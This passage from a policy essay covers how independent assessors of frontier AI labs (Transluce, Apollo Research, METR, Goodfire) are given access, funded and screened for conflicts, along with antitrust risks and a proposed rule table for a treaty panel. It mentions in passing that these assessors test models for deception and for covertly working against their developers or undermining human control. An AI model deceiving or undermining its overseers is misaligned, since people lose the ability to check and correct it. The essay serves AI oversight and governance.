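Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and it takes no payment. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest, so the company under assessment helps decide whether its assessors are independent. Transluce may not publish results on models that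 OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

These terms would prevent Transluce from publishing the hidden result in the worked case, because it concerns an unreleased model. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a different restriction. It can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the engineer's lab had the same terms and she mentioned the result to an assessor over lunch, the lab could decline to confirm it, though the assessor could at least publish that refusal.

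The assessors also have different financial ties. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges the parties it works for a market rate, but never makes its fee depend on the result. It also recuses staff with a financial interest in the company. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Assessors should declare talks with a possible buyer even if no sale follows.

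Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the labs to restrain one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with lab staff. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The social ties would be hard to avoid in such a small field, but a treaty could make access compulsory so that labs could not revoke it.

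*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, as a minimum, assessors should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties to the lab. A treaty panel would also need its secretariat to choose the assessors and receive their complete reports, which a few cleared staff could read under secrecy rules like those for chemical weapons inspectors. The panel could then base its advice on evidence that someone outside both the lab and the assessor's organisation had checked.

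Frontier labs could fund the assessors without making any assessor dependent on a single lab. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into, starting with members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum also controlled the spending, assessors would depend on the whole industry rather than on one company. A treaty could instead set the contributions and let the secretariat spend them.

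### When rival labs advise together

Competition law in the United States and the EU restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or shut out a competitor. Labs would need protection like that of the ozone panel's working groups, but with clear limits, because a discussion of when a model is safe to release can easily become an agreement on release timing.

Large labs could also support a test because it hurts smaller ones. If a test costs $5 million per model, testing one model takes 0.05% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion and 10% for a developer with $50 million. An expensive test might therefore raise the value of the engineer's shares, so nobody should assume that she would oppose it. Unanimous support from the largest labs would also be weak evidence that a test is good.

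American law generally protects companies from antitrust claims when they jointly petition a government. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private standards body to keep plastic pipe out of its code, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they did not have this protection. An international panel is neither a national legislature nor a private association, so labs could not be sure how a court would treat their advice to it.

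The panel can avoid most of this antitrust risk by questioning labs separately and in writing. If the labs have to meet, a competition lawyer from the secretariat should attend, keep a record and stop any talk of prices, customers or release dates. Governments could exempt the official meetings from antitrust claims without exempting agreements the labs make elsewhere. The industry council that Morse and colleagues proposed would need such safeguards, because its members could add a footnote only after agreeing on a common position.

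Assessors can also leak information between rival labs. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Brundage and colleagues note that shared auditors raise concerns about this. In mergers, companies use "clean teams", who may read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An assessor could similarly assign different people to each lab and let only a few of them compare the results.

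### Would strict rules leave the panel ignorant?

The people who know the most about frontier models often own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all of them from audits would leave too few qualified people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls a blanket ban on anyone with past lab connections impractical and undesirable.

A panel could find enough qualified members without ties to frontier labs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the AI research it would restrict. If there are 5,000 and labs employ or fund 90% of them, the other 500 are more than enough for a panel of 20. They could judge whether a test is well designed, but few would have seen an unreleased model. Strict conflict-of-interest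 rules would therefore mainly deprive the panel of facts about those models. It can get these from inspectors or by calling lab engineers as witnesses, without giving the engineers a vote.

This reply is weaker if the facts are hard to interpret without help from the people who produced them. A table of test scores, for example, may mean little to someone who does not know how the lab trained the model. The panel should be able to question the engineer repeatedly while it drafts, not just once at a hearing.

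But insiders do not always know the answer either. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and warns against relying on opaque judgement to develop safety standards. If insiders disagree, publishing more of the evidence so that many researchers can work on the question would help a panel more than adding one insider's opinion.

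### A minimum set of rules

The best arrangement would combine three of the designs. Experts without lab ties would write the advice, labs would answer their questions, and treaty staff would check the labs' answers. Outside assessors could do the checking until the treaty body had enough staff. Several of the necessary rules already exist elsewhere.

| Rule | Has anyone tried it? |
| --- | --- |
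| Nobody who works for a frontier lab or directly owns its shares writes or decides the advice | Partly: the seabed treaty bans financial interests, and the EU's AI panel excludes people who depend on AI providers |
| Members publish their interests from the past four years | Partly: WHO's form covers four years, and the ozone panel publishes current interests |
| Declarations cover lab grants, free computing, access and job or takeover talks | Grants yes; no treaty panel described here appears to ask specifically about access |
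| An outsider judges conflicts, and the panel publishes every recusal | Partly: the International Monetary Fund used an outside officer for its staff |
| Staff sell their shares and wait before and after working on a lab's models | Waiting periods are common in financial auditing |
| Labs answer written questions about all relevant tests, including failed ones | Partly: the European Commission can demand documents from AI developers |
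| The secretariat chooses the assessors and receives unredacted reports | Not for AI; chemical weapons inspectors already see company secrets |
| Labs give advice separately, or together with a competition lawyer present | Partly: the ozone working groups had antitrust protection |

Governments could write the rules on declarations, shares and waiting periods into a panel's procedures as soon as they created it. Requiring labs to answer questions and provide unredacted reports would also take national laws, above all in the countries where the labs are based. Without such laws, a secretariat that writes to a lab can expect a reply like the one the British committee received.
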